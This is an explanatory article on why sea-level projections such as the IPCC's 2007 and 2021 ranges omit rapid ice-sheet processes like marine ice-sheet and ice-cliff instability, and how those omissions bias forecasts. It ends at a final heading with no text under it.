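# Rapid ice-sheet collapse left out of sea-level projections, and how omitted processes bias forecasts

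## What is a sea-level projection, and what can it leave out?

A sea-level projection is an estimate of how far the average surface of the ocean will rise by a future date, given a path for greenhouse-gas emissions. The standard projections come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the IPCC's 2021 report, *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues) projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100, relative to the 1995–2014 average, if emissions stay high. "Likely" here means at least a 66% chance that the rise falls within the range.

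Such ranges come largely from computer models, which leave out some of the ways ice can behave. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica may be able to lose ice much faster than they do now, for example if ice resting on ground below sea level retreats inland, or if tall ice cliffs collapse at the coast. Modellers have often omitted these processes because they could not quantify them reliably. The IPCC's main table of 2007 excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and the 2021 range above still excludes the processes that scientists understand least. Readers can easily mistake that range for a full account of possible sea-level change, when it covers only the effects of the modelled processes.

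### The parts that make up the total

Sea level is already rising, and the rise is speeding up. Fox-Kemper and colleagues estimate that it rose about 0.20 m between 1901 and 2018, averaging 3.7 mm a year from 2006 to 2018. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025), give a rate of 4.5 mm a year for 2023.

No single model can compute all the causes of this rise, so researchers estimate each one separately and then combine the results. Seawater expands as it warms (thermal expansion), and mountain glaciers and small ice caps melt. Changes in water stored on land can raise or lower sea level, because people pump groundwater that ends up in the ocean and hold other water back behind dams. The remaining cause is the two ice sheets. Their mass depends on surface mass balance (snowfall minus melting and evaporation at the top of the ice) and ice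 discharge (the ice that flows off the land into the sea).

The table shows the size of each part, using figures from Fox-Kemper and colleagues. The projections are medians in metres, with likely ranges in brackets. The IPCC labels the low-emissions scenario SSP1-2.6 and the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5.

| Component | Observed rate, 2006–2018 (mm a year) | Rise by 2100, low emissions (m) | Rise by 2100, high emissions (m) |
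|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 1.39 | 0.14 (0.11–0.18) | 0.30 (0.24–0.36) |
| Glaciers | 0.62 | 0.09 (0.07–0.11) | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Greenland | 0.63 | 0.06 (0.01–0.10) | 0.13 (0.09–0.18) |
| Antarctica | 0.37 | 0.11 (0.03–0.27) | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) |
| Land water | 0.60 | 0.03 (0.01–0.04) | 0.03 (0.01–0.04) |
| Total | 3.61 | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) |

(The observed column counts the small glaciers around the edges of Greenland and Antarctica with the ice sheets, while the projections count them with the glaciers.)

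The components' medians add up to the total's median, apart from rounding, but the ends of their ranges don't add up to the ends of the total's range. Under high emissions, the five upper ends sum to 1.13 m, but the upper end of the total is 1.01 m, because the components are unlikely to all come out high at once.

Of the five contributors in the table, Antarctica added the least in 2006–2018, yet under high emissions its range is 0.31 m wide, about as wide as the other four ranges put together. The range is also skewed upward, reaching 0.22 m above the median but only 0.09 m below it. Colleoni, Naish and colleagues, in *Antarctica's uncertain contribution to sea level rise*, trace this mainly to how the ice moves. Little of the Antarctic surface melts, and most of the loss happens where ice meets ocean. Warmer air also carries more snow to the continent, which offsets part of the loss.

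In Greenland, discharge and surface mass balance have behaved differently. Discharge stayed within about 6% of a constant level from 1972 to 1999, jumped by 18% between 2000 and 2005, and then grew slowly. Surface melting has since become the larger part of Greenland's ice loss. Surface mass balance follows air temperature and snowfall, which climate models simulate directly. Discharge also depends on the shape of the ground, the friction beneath the ice and the warmth of the water at the ice's edge. Nearly all the processes that could cause rapid ice loss would do so by increasing discharge.

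### Why a small error in ice matters

Glaciologists express the size of an ice sheet as its sea-level equivalent, the amount sea level would rise if all of its ice went into the ocean. Stokes and colleagues give 7.4 m for Greenland, 5.3 m for West Antarctica and 52.2 m for East Antarctica. All the world's other glaciers come to about 0.32 m. Sources differ somewhat on the split between West and East Antarctica, and Colleoni and colleagues use roughly 4 m and 54 m. Estimates of the Antarctic total vary less, and *Bedmap3 updated ice bed, surface and thickness gridded datasets for Antarctica* (Pritchard, 2025) gives 58 m, the same as the previous edition of that map.

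Glaciers cannot add more than about 0.32 m to sea level, which limits how far a projection can underestimate their contribution. Antarctica holds too much ice for its total to be a useful limit. The median projection of 0.12 m is about 0.2% of the continent's ice. A model that misjudged the loss by 0.5% of the continent's ice would be wrong by 0.29 m, more than twice the projected contribution.

According to Pritchard, nearly 47% of the land under Antarctica's ice lies below sea level, and the ice there is the most exposed to the ocean. Most of the ice in East Antarctica cannot be lost quickly, and nobody expects the whole continent's ice to melt by 2100.

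### What an ice-sheet model computes

An ice-sheet model divides the ice into a grid and moves forward in short steps of time. At each step it computes how fast the ice flows and then how much the thickness changes in every cell. The second calculation is bookkeeping:

∂H/∂t = a − m − ∇·(Hu)

Here H is the ice thickness, a is the surface mass balance, m is melting from below, and u is the flow velocity averaged over the depth. The last term is the ice that flows out of a cell minus the ice that flows in. If more ice flows out than in, and snow does not make up the difference, the ice there gets thinner.

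Finding u is the hard part. Ice is a very stiff fluid that moves under its own weight, partly by deforming and partly by sliding over its bed. In the usual flow law, the rate of deformation is roughly proportional to the cube of the stress, so doubling the stress makes ice deform about eight times as fast. Solving the full equations for a whole ice sheet takes a lot of computing, and modellers commonly use simplified versions that drop some of the forces.

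The model also needs data on places where few measurements exist. Bedmap3 maps Antarctica in cells 500 m across, but 93% of its ice-thickness cells hold values interpolated between measurements. When Pritchard compared new measurements with the older map's interpolated values, the typical difference was 171 m. An error of that size could matter a lot near the coast, where the depth of the bed helps determine whether ice rests on it or floats.

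A process affects the result only if the model includes it. If the modeller holds the front of a glacier in place, no amount of warming in that model will make the front break off and retreat. The equation above will still balance, and nothing in the output will show that the front might retreat.

### Ensembles and percentiles

A single model run gives only one number, so researchers make a set of runs, called an ensemble. The runs may come from several models given the same task, or from one model with varied settings. For the ice sheets, the 2021 assessment drew on the Ice Sheet Model Intercomparison Project (ISMIP6), in which modelling groups ran a common set of experiments on their own models. Researchers then built an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of those models, to estimate results for combinations of conditions that nobody had run. For Antarctica, Fox-Kemper and colleagues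 combined these results with those of a second multi-model project.

A percentile is a position in the sorted results. If a hundred runs are sorted from the lowest sea-level rise to the highest, the 17th percentile is the value that about 17 of them do not exceed. About 66 runs fall between the 17th and 83rd percentiles, and the median, or 50th percentile, is in the middle.

An ensemble's percentile range shows what share of model runs fall between two values. Treating that share as a probability for the real ocean requires a judgement about how well the ensemble represents the ocean, and the IPCC has changed its judgement. In 2013 it called the climate models' 5th–95th percentile range, which covers 90% of the results, only "likely". In 2021 it used the same word for the 17th–83rd percentile range, after recalibrating the temperatures that drive the projections. Both choices are defensible,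 but neither follows from the count of runs alone. Close agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the ensemble represents the ocean well, because runs that all omit the same process can share the same error.

### Scenario, parametric and structural uncertainty

The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to the same report, describes uncertainty as incomplete knowledge and names several sources, including imprecise data, poor understanding of critical processes and unpredictable human behaviour. For sea level, it helps to sort the sources into three kinds, because more computing or more model runs will reduce some but not others.

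Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about how much people will emit. Emissions make little difference to the median rise by 2050, which is 0.19 m under the low-emissions scenario and 0.23 m under the high one, because the ocean and the ice respond slowly. By 2100, the medians are 0.44 m and 0.77 m.

Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the numbers inside a model. For example, the 2021 projections compute thermal expansion with a simple two-layer model of the climate, whose settings include how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide and how much the ocean expands for each unit of heat. Varying such settings within plausible limits, while keeping the equations the same, gives 0.24 to 0.36 m of thermal expansion under high emissions.

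Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model has the right equations and includes the right processes. Under high emissions, the headline projection for Antarctica has a median of 0.12 m. Fox-Kemper and colleagues also report results from a model that includes the collapse of tall ice cliffs, which gives a median of 0.34 m and a range of 0.19 to 0.53 m. The comparison is rough because the ice-cliff figures come from a single model and the headline figures from many, so other differences between the models contribute to the gap. The IPCC also has low confidence in the ice-cliff figures. Still, the 0.22 m difference between these medians is much larger than the 0.01 m by which the Antarctic median changes between emissions scenarios in the headline projections.

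A projection that omits a process can also be higher than one that includes it. Under low emissions, the ice-cliff model gives 0.08 m for Antarctica, slightly less than the headline 0.11 m. An omission therefore does not by itself show that the true figure is higher. The direction of the error depends on which process is missing and under what conditions it would operate.

### Projections, forecasts and the word "conservative"

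Unlike a forecast, a projection is a claim about what will happen if certain conditions hold. *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that repeats the IPCC's wording, distinguishes projections from predictions on the grounds that projections depend on an emissions scenario, which may or may not come about. The World Bank adds on its climate portal that a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely".

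This definition covers only the emissions scenario, but a sea-level projection also depends on which processes its models include. The scenario is hard to overlook because its name usually appears beside the number. The list of processes tends to be in a footnote or methods section, and newspapers and planning documents leave it out when they copy the range. Governments can, at least in principle, choose an emissions path, but no one can choose whether Antarctica has ice cliffs. Turning a projection into a forecast would require weighing the scenarios against each other and making some allowance for the processes missing from the models.

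The word "conservative" adds to the confusion because it has two opposite meanings. Scientists usually call an estimate conservative when it is low and claims no more than the evidence supports. Stokes and colleagues use the word this way when they cite "conservative estimates" that 20 cm of rise by 2050, without adaptation, would cost the 136 largest coastal cities US$1 trillion or more a year in floods, implying that the true cost could well be greater. Engineers call a design conservative when it is safe because it assumes a heavier load than the structure will probably meet. If a scientist calls a projected rise of 0.5 m conservative, meaning that the sea may well rise further, the builder of a sea wall may conclude that 0.5 m already includes a safety margin. Leaving out a poorly understood process often makes a projection conservative in the scientist's sense but unsafe in the engineer's,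 so "too low" and "on the safe side" are clearer terms.

Suppose a port authority reads that sea level is likely to rise 0.63 to 1.01 m under high emissions. Even if the models included every important process, "likely" would still allow up to a 34% chance of a rise outside that range. Fox-Kemper and colleagues also warn that the excluded processes could together add more than another metre by 2100, which they consider unlikely but cannot rule out. Can the authority conclude from this range that a rise of 1.5 m is improbable, or only that the modelled processes rarely produce one?

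## How could a marine ice sheet lose ice quickly?

Whether the port authority can dismiss a rise of 1.5 m depends mostly on how fast West Antarctica can lose ice. Most of the ice there rests on rock below sea level, which makes it a marine ice sheet. In places the rock is more than 2.5 km below sea level (DeConto, Pollard and colleagues, 2021, *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea-level rise from Antarctica*). A marine ice sheet can flow into the ocean and float off even where the air stays below freezing, whereas an ice sheet on higher ground has to melt in place, which takes thousands of years.

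Ice spreads outward from the interior under its own weight until it reaches water deep enough to float it. It lifts off the bed at the grounding line, and the floating ice beyond is an ice shelf. Ice adds to sea level when it crosses the grounding line. Its later melting makes almost no further difference, because floating ice already displaces its own weight of water. But a shelf affects sea level indirectly by dragging against the sides of its bay and high points on the seabed. This resistance, called buttressing, slows the ice behind the shelf, and the effect can reach hundreds of kilometres inland, according to *The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets under 1.5°C global warming* by Pattyn, Ritz and colleagues.

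### Retreat over a bed that deepens inland

In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide could set off a rapid loss of West Antarctic ice and raise sea level by about 5 m. He expected the doubling within about 50 years if fossil-fuel use kept growing. Mercer thought the ice sheet could survive only behind its large ice shelves, and he noted that none exist where midsummer air rises above freezing. Midsummer temperatures averaged about −4 to −5 °C at the fronts of the two largest shelves, the Ross and the Filchner–Ronne, so he estimated that roughly 5 °C of local warming would threaten the shelves.

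Today the main threat is melting from below. *Updated grounding line mapping in the Amundsen Sea Embayment, Antarctica* (Andersen, Millan and colleagues, 2025) describes warm, salty deep water flowing under the ice shelves on the Pacific side of West Antarctica and melting them fastest near the grounding line.

Four years before Mercer's warning, Weertman (1974), in *Stability of the junction of an ice sheet and an ice shelf*, worked out why a marine ice sheet might not recover from a disturbance. He considered a bed below sea level that was flat until the weight of the ice pressed it down, and found that no ice sheet on it could keep a stable size. The ice sheet would either shrink until it vanished or grow to the edge of the continental shelf. A stable size was possible only if the bed sloped downward from the centre towards the sea. Weertman could not tell which case described West Antarctica,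 and thought it "entirely possible" that the ice sheet was already disintegrating.

Glaciologists argued about this for three decades. Richard Hindmarsh, for one, held that a grounding line pushed slightly out of place would just stay in its new position. Schoof (2007), in *Ice sheet grounding line dynamics*, went a long way towards settling the argument with a formula for the flow of ice across the grounding line, which he checked against a more detailed numerical model:

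q = K × h^((m+n+3)/(m+1))

Here q is the volume of ice that crosses each metre of the grounding line per year, and h is the ice thickness there. K combines the softness of the ice, the slipperiness of the bed, gravity and the densities of ice and water. The exponent n, which is 3, is the power of the stress in the flow law for ice. The exponent m describes how friction at the bed grows with sliding speed. Schoof used m = 1/3, so friction doubles when the ice slides eight times as fast. The exponent on h is then (1/3 + 3 + 3) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 4.75.

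The exponent is large because several effects combine. Thicker ice at the grounding line stands higher above the water and spreads under greater stress, and the rate of spreading rises with the cube of that stress. A taller column of ice also moves through each metre of grounding line.

Suppose a grounding line sits where the bed is 600 m below sea level. Ice begins to float when its weight equals that of the water it displaces, which at this depth means a thickness of about 670 m. If the grounding line retreats to where the bed is 660 m deep, the ice there must be 10% thicker. The flow rises by a factor of 1.1^4.75, so about 57% more ice enters the sea. If the ice were 20% thicker, the flow would be about 2.4 times the original.

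Snowfall cannot replace the extra ice lost when the grounding line retreats into deeper water, because the slightly smaller ice sheet catches slightly less snow. The ice near the grounding line therefore thins, more of it floats, and the grounding line retreats again into still deeper water. Glaciologists call this marine ice-sheet instability. On a bed that rises inland, retreat brings the grounding line to thinner ice, the flow drops sharply, and the retreat stops.

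Schoof also found that such a retreat can be hard to reverse. In simulations with a basin behind a shallow sill, he softened the ice until the grounding line retreated across the basin. To advance the line back over the basin, he had to make the ice considerably stiffer than it had been when the line retreated, so a brief disturbance could have a lasting effect.

### What can stop the retreat

Schoof's formula describes a slice of ice with no side walls that slides rapidly over a uniformly slippery bed and ends in a floating shelf that touches neither land nor the seabed. Melting such a shelf would not affect the ice upstream. Most real shelves sit in bays or catch on the seabed, which holds back the ice behind them, so the formula needs a correction for this buttressing.

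If an ice shelf halves the stress pulling on the ice at the grounding line, the flow there falls to about 21% of its unbuttressed value. Removing the shelf would therefore make the flow nearly five times as fast, assuming the same ice thickness and before counting any effect of the bed. Schoof cautioned that no fixed correction for buttressing works for a real glacier, because the shelf changes shape as the glacier retreats.

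DeConto and colleagues call grounding lines on inland-deepening beds "conditionally unstable". A retreating glacier can stop at a ridge, or when a new ice shelf forms that is thick enough to catch on shallow rock. A bed that deepens inland makes runaway retreat possible, but whether it happens depends partly on the shelf and the details of the bed.

Satellite records from the Amundsen Sea fit this explanation fairly well. *Rapid Grounding Line Retreat in Key Regions of Antarctica* (Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026) summarises a survey of the grounding line from 1996 to 2025. The line retreated by up to 42 km at Smith Glacier, 33 km at Pine Island Glacier and 26 km at Thwaites Glacier. Retreat was greatest where deep troughs carry warm water to the ice, particularly where the bed slopes down inland. About 77% of Antarctica's grounding line stayed where it was over the same period.

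The retreat of Smith Glacier and its neighbour Pope has since paused. Andersen and colleagues found that both grounding lines were in the same place in 2025 as in 2018–2020. Researchers had noted in 2016 that Pope's bed began to rise 4.5 km behind the grounding line and might halt the retreat, which did stop after about 6 km. Smith now rests on flat or slightly rising ground, but another 3 to 7 km of retreat would bring it to a bed that deepens again.

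Such pauses may have causes besides the bed. Pattyn and colleagues suggest that weaker ocean melting and stronger buttressing may together have caused a recent slowdown at Pine Island. With only a few decades of observations, it is hard to distinguish an instability from an ordinary response to warm water.

### Meltwater and the loss of ice shelves

Warm water thins an ice shelf over years or decades, but meltwater on the surface can destroy one within weeks through hydrofracture. A dry crevasse stops deepening where the surrounding ice squeezes it shut. Water is denser than ice, so if a crevasse stays full, the water pushes the walls apart harder than the ice presses them together, and the crack can run through the whole shelf. A layer of old snow (firn) normally protects the shelf by soaking up meltwater, which then refreezes. Once the firn is full, water collects on the surface and drains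 into the cracks.

The Larsen B Ice Shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up over several weeks in early 2002 after meltwater spread across it. It lost about 3,250 km² of ice, according to the BBC's *Antarctic glacier's rapid retreat sparks scientific 'whodunnit'*. Pattyn and colleagues think several processes probably contributed, including water in crevasses, the bending of the shelf as surface lakes drained, and ocean swell that reached it because there was little sea ice.

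The lost shelf was already afloat, so any effect on sea level came from the glaciers behind it. Ochwat, Scambos and colleagues report in *Record grounded glacier retreat caused by an ice plain calving process* that these glaciers sped up by as much as eight times. The speedup is about the clearest evidence that buttressing matters as much as the theory implies, though the glaciers were too small to add much to sea level.

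Larsen B lay far north, in one of the warmest parts of Antarctica. DeConto and colleagues report that the air above the continent's largest shelves is still too cold to produce meltwater at the rates associated with break-up. Most of the studies that Pattyn and colleagues reviewed found that widespread shelf collapse by 2100 would probably require high emissions.

### Cliffs too tall to stand

If an ice shelf breaks away from thick ice, it can leave a cliff at the front of the glacier. Seawater presses against the lower part of the cliff and helps hold it up, but nothing supports the part above the water. The taller that part is, the greater the stress inside it, and above some height the ice breaks. If the ice behind is thicker, the next cliff is taller and breaks too. This hypothesised chain of failures is called marine ice-cliff instability.

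The usual estimate for the maximum height is about 100 m. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections*, take it from calculations by the glaciologists Bassis and Walker, and say that the ice must be about 1,000 m thick to expose such a cliff. The thickness follows from the densities of ice and seawater. Ice on the point of floating stands above the water by

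height above water = thickness × (1 − density of ice ÷ density of seawater).

If ice has a density of 917 kg per cubic metre and seawater 1,028, about 10.8% of the thickness of floating ice is above the water. A 100 m cliff therefore needs ice about 900 m thick, in water more than 800 m deep. Rounding the densities to 900 and 1,000 gives a thickness of 1,000 m.

Thwaites Glacier now ends in water about 600 m deep, where ice on the verge of floating would form a cliff roughly 70 m above the water. If the estimate that cliffs fail at 100 m is right, the glacier would have to retreat into deeper water before its cliffs could fail. Marine ice-sheet instability could cause that retreat, and so might trigger marine ice-cliff instability.

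The maximum height of a stable ice cliff depends on how damaged the ice is. DeConto and colleagues report that a cliff of flawless ice might stand more than 500 m high if it emerged slowly. Stress calculations for ordinary glacier ice give a limit of about 200 m, and deep crevasses reduce this to about 100 m or less. In one model of badly damaged ice, cliffs only 60 m high fractured. Ice at flotation forms a cliff that high when it is about 560 m thick, and Thwaites would already have a cliff at least that high if its front were clear of floating ice.

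Several things could stop one cliff collapse from leading to the next. The glacier may retreat into shallower water, where its cliffs are lower. The ice may stretch and thin before it fractures, which also lowers the cliff. A new ice shelf or a dense jam of icebergs and sea ice (mélange) may form and hold back the glacier front.

Ochwat and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed the instability in nature, while DeConto and colleagues stress that hydrofracture and the breaking of ice cliffs have been observed. Both can be true, because a cliff can shed ice without starting a runaway retreat.

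Jakobshavn Isbræ, a Greenland glacier about 1,000 m thick, lost its ice shelf in the late 1990s. It then retreated more than 12 km into thicker ice, at times with a cliff about 100 m high at its front. From 2002 to 2015 the front shed ice at about 13 km a year, though the glacier's forward flow replaced most of it. When the nearby ocean cooled, the glacier advanced again.

### Seawater beneath grounded ice

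As tides raise and lower an ice shelf, the grounding line moves back and forth across a grounding zone, which can be several kilometres wide where the bed is nearly flat. At high tide the edge of the grounded ice lifts slightly, and seawater can push in between the ice and the bed. If this water is warm enough, it melts ice that rests on the ground at low tide. The thinned ice floats more easily, so the next tide can reach further inland.

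Andersen and colleagues looked for such movement by comparing radar images that two satellites took a day apart in early 2025. Ice that rises and falls with the tide shows up as closely spaced bands. At Thwaites they found signs of seawater behind the grounding line, in the same place where other researchers had reported it in 2023, so the intrusions seem to recur. The radar measures the movement of the ice surface but not the water temperature or the amount of melting, and they say only that the intrusions may increase melting.

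If seawater melts ice upstream of the grounding line, models that apply ocean melting only to floating ice will underestimate how fast ice is lost. Schoof wrote in 2007 that it was unclear how ocean melting could reduce friction under a glacier unless seawater could leak upstream of the grounding line. DeConto and colleagues mention a model that reproduced an ancient retreat in East Antarctica by including melting upstream of the grounding line, without cliff collapse, but they add that other researchers have questioned its physics. The evidence that seawater gets under Thwaites is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much ice it melts.

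### The retreat of Hektoria Glacier

Hektoria was one of the glaciers that flowed into Larsen B. After 2011, sea ice attached to the coast filled the empty bay and partly steadied the glacier, which grew a new floating tongue. The sea ice broke up in January 2022, and by March 2023 the glacier's front had retreated about 25 km.

The first 16 km of ice lost was floating, and it broke away mostly as flat-topped icebergs. In November and December 2022 the front retreated another 8.2 km, including 2 km in three days after Christmas. Ochwat and colleagues argue that this later ice rested on the seabed, which is disputed. If they are right, the retreat was nearly ten times as fast as any previously published for grounded ice.

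Ochwat and colleagues propose that the lower part of Hektoria Glacier lay on an ice plain, a flat stretch of bed where the ice presses only lightly on the ground. As the glacier thinned, much of the ice on the plain came close to floating at nearly the same time. Buoyancy then lifted the front, and blocks broke off and toppled. Neither of the two instabilities explains the retreat well, because the cliffs rarely stood more than 60 m high and the team found no retreat over a bed that deepens inland.

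Ochwat and colleagues have several pieces of evidence that the ice was grounded. Bumps on the surface stayed in place from 2011 to 2022, whereas bumps on a floating tongue would have drifted seaward with the ice. The icebergs were flat-topped until the front crossed the proposed grounding line, and after that they toppled over. Seismometers also recorded six glacier earthquakes, which can occur when a capsizing iceberg shoves against the glacier. Four of them closely matched retreats visible in satellite images.

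Other researchers place the grounding line further inland, which would mean this ice was afloat. One group found a radar signal that varied with the tides and interpreted it as the ice moving up and down. Ochwat and colleagues attribute the same signal to the glacier slowing at low tide, when more of its weight rests on the bed. Frazer Christie, a glaciologist at Airbus, told the BBC that it is very difficult to measure such fast-flowing ice accurately with radar.

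Christine Batchelor of Newcastle University finds the mechanism plausible but is not fully convinced that it happened at Hektoria. She led an earlier study of seabed marks from the former Scandinavian ice sheet. The marks are separate evidence for rapid retreat across ice plains, and suggest that the ice sheet's grounding line once retreated by 55 to 610 m a day.

The effect on sea level was tiny either way. Ochwat and colleagues estimate that at least 36 km³ of grounded ice was lost between November 2022 and March 2023. That much ice would raise global sea level by about 0.1 mm, and the true figure is smaller because most of the ice was already displacing seawater. The argument matters more for Thwaites and Pine Island, where researchers have also identified ice plains. If lightly grounded ice can disappear this quickly, a model that moves a glacier's front back gradually could get the speed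 of retreat badly wrong.

### What "collapse" means in years

Scientists use the word "collapse" for events on very different timescales. Larsen B collapsed in weeks. Pegler (2018) describes a total or partial collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet that could raise sea level by several metres over the next few centuries. No one expects the whole ice sheet to break up in weeks, as someone who has seen the satellite pictures of Larsen B might imagine.

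Researchers also distinguish between ice that will eventually be lost and ice that will be lost by a given date. Ice is committed to loss when the warming so far is enough to eventually remove it, if temperatures do not fall. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) describes an attempt to find out how much ice is committed to loss. Ricarda Winkelmann and colleagues divided Antarctica into 18 basins, raised the global temperature in small steps in an ice-sheet model, and mapped each basin's long-term response.

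Some basins lost ice gradually as the temperature rose, but others had a threshold beyond which loss sped up out of proportion to the warming. The basins of the Amundsen Sea and the Ronne Ice Shelf had the lowest thresholds and may already have crossed them at today's warming of about 1.3 °C. About 40% of West Antarctica's ice may therefore be committed to loss. Parts of East Antarctica could cross their thresholds at 2 to 3 °C. Winkelmann warns that "crossing a tipping point doesn't mean immediate collapse", because losses on this scale take centuries.

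A planner can learn little about 2100 from the committed total. As a rough estimate, losing that 40% would raise the sea by about 2 m if it holds a proportionate share of West Antarctica's 5.3 m of sea-level equivalent. Spread evenly over 500 years, that loss would add about 0.3 m by 2100, but over 2,000 years it would add only about 0.08 m. Real losses would be uneven and could start slowly, then speed up. The simulations of DeConto and colleagues, which include cliff collapse, show this pattern under very high emissions, with a median Antarctic contribution of 0.34 m by 2100 and 9.57 m by 2300.

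A process can therefore add a lot to sea level in the long run but little this century. A port planning to 2100 needs to know how soon rapid loss could begin and how fast it would then proceed.

### Why these processes are hard to simulate

Timing is also the hardest thing to model. The zone where grounded ice turns into floating ice may be only a few ice thicknesses long, and many models use grid cells larger than that. Schoof compared a detailed model with two simplified versions of it. The final ice-sheet widths agreed to within 20 km, but the time the grounding line took to retreat across a shallow sill differed by thousands of years. Changing the grid spacing also altered the timing but barely affected the final state. Schoof had started these runs close to a tipping point, where small differences can grow, but glaciers near a tipping point are the ones relevant to rapid collapse.

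Errors in the map of the bed have a similar effect. A model could predict retreat where an unmapped ridge would stop the real glacier, or miss a retreat that an unmapped trough would allow. At Hektoria, two widely used maps of the bed differ dramatically, and neither fits the ice thickness that Ochwat and colleagues worked out from the icebergs. Aircraft had surveyed the glacier with radar for years, but few measurements near the grounding line located the bed reliably.

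Friction is even harder to determine, because nobody can measure it directly across a whole glacier. Modellers usually infer it from how fast the surface moves today. In Schoof's formula, halving the friction coefficient raises the flow across the grounding line by about 68%. The flow also depends on the assumed friction law. If friction rises in direct proportion to sliding speed (m = 1), the exponent on thickness falls from 4.75 to 3.5, and a 10% increase in ice thickness raises the flow by 40% instead of 57%. DeConto and colleagues note that other friction laws can speed up the loss considerably once the shelves have gone.

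Ice-sheet models use equations that treat ice as a slowly flowing fluid, which makes fracture hard to include. A crack depends on flaws far smaller than a grid cell, so modellers use simple rules for when a cliff fails and how fast it retreats. They have little evidence for setting the retreat speed. Kopp and colleagues point out that the few glaciers with cliffs of the right size mostly end in fjords 5 to 12 km wide, where the walls and the mélange help to hold the ice back. The main trunk of Thwaites is about 120 km wide and faces open sea. Its cliffs might therefore retreat faster than any that glaciologists have measured, and no ice front that wide and tall exists today to test the rules against.

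## What did the IPCC's 2007 range leave out, and why?

When the IPCC published its fourth assessment report in 2007, no ice-sheet model could simulate most of the processes described above. The report projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 m by 2090–2099, relative to 1980–1999. The lower figure comes from scenario B1, in which the world economy shifts towards services and cleaner technology. The upper figure comes from A1FI, a scenario of very rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, which has a range of 0.26 to 0.59 m.

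These figures appeared in the summary for policymakers, the short document that governments approve line by line. The label above them reads "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Dynamical changes are changes in ice discharge, so the range excludes nearly every way an ice sheet could lose ice quickly.

Each range covers the 5th to 95th percentile of the model results. *Climate Change 2007* (2007), the IPCC's full scientific volume, explains why the IPCC did not assign a probability to this spread, although it had done so for temperature. Sea-level records were shorter and less certain than temperature records, and the methods for projecting land ice had errors of unknown size. Readers therefore could not treat 0.59 m, the top of the A1FI range, as a level that the sea had only a 5% chance of passing under that scenario.

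### How much ice flow the range included

The IPCC's range included two small effects of changes in ice flow, although the label could easily suggest that it left out such changes altogether. The first was the slow change in flow that follows when snowfall and melting alter the shape of an ice sheet, which models of the time could simulate. The second was the faster flow that glaciologists had recently observed, for which the IPCC added a constant.

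The IPCC based its constant for faster ice flow on the ice loss measured from 1993 to 2003. *Ice-sheet processes*, a set of University of Reading slides by Jonathan Gregory, who helped write the 2007 report, gives the rates as 0.21 ± 0.35 mm of sea-level rise a year for Antarctica and 0.21 ± 0.07 mm a year for Greenland. The IPCC attributed all of Antarctica's loss and half of Greenland's to faster flow, which comes to 0.32 ± 0.35 mm a year. It assumed that this rate would stay the same, which adds about 3.5 ± 3.9 cm over 110 years.

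In *The IPCC sea level numbers*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2007) rebuilt the central estimate for A1FI from its parts. The table shows his figures beside the IPCC's ranges.

| Component, A1FI scenario | Central estimate (cm) | 5–95% range (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 28 | 17 to 41 |
| Glaciers and small ice caps | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Surface mass balance of the ice sheets | −3 | Greenland 2 to 12, Antarctica −14 to −3 |
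| Constant ice flow | 3 | about 0 to 7 |
| Total | 40 | 26 to 59 |

The surface mass balance term is negative because, in the models, Antarctica gains more mass from snowfall than Greenland loses through melting. This cancels the ice-flow term, so in the central estimate the two ice sheets together add nothing to sea level by the 2090s. News reports often gave the central estimate as 43 cm, which was the midpoint of the range in earlier drafts. The midpoint is a little higher than the sum of the terms because some of the uncertainties extend further upward than downward.

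### What if the flow changed?

The IPCC's 2007 report also includes estimates based on two other assumptions about ice flow. If the recent speed-up was a brief adjustment, it would die away over the coming decades. Letting it fall to about 37% of its starting rate after a century lowers the projected rise by 2 cm. If the speed-up was instead a response to warming, it might grow in proportion to global temperature. This adds 0.1 to 0.2 m to the upper end of the range, depending on the scenario. For A1FI, the upper end would rise by 0.17 m, from 0.59 to 0.76 m.

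If discharge grew in step with temperature, faster flow in Antarctica would add about 1.3 mm a year to sea level under A1FI by the 2090s, five to ten times the recent rate. This assumption includes no threshold, so even the higher figure does not represent marine ice-sheet instability.

The IPCC also made a rough estimate of how fast Antarctica could lose ice. It put the area of fast-flowing ice that reaches the sea directly, or through only a small ice shelf, at 270,000 km². If all of that ice thinned by 2 m a year, roughly the rate glaciologists had measured in the faster-thinning parts of the Amundsen Sea coast, sea level would rise by about 1.5 mm a year, or 15 cm in a century. The IPCC called this "an indicative upper limit". The limit holds only if thinning does not become much faster than it already was at those glaciers and the largest ice shelves stay in place.

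The IPCC would not say how likely any of these assumptions was. It wrote in the summary that it could not exclude larger values and knew too little to give "a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise".

The range also left out a feedback in the carbon cycle. As the planet warms, land and ocean absorb a smaller share of the carbon dioxide that people emit, so more of it stays in the air. The IPCC included this feedback in its temperature projections, which reached 6.4 °C, but not in the sea-level projections printed beside them, which assumed at most 5.2 °C of warming. Rahmstorf estimated that 6.4 °C of warming would add roughly 15 cm to the upper end of the sea-level range. Adding another 20 cm for ice flow raises the upper end from 59 cm to 94 cm, and he thought that a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out.

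### Why 59 cm was not a cut from 88 cm

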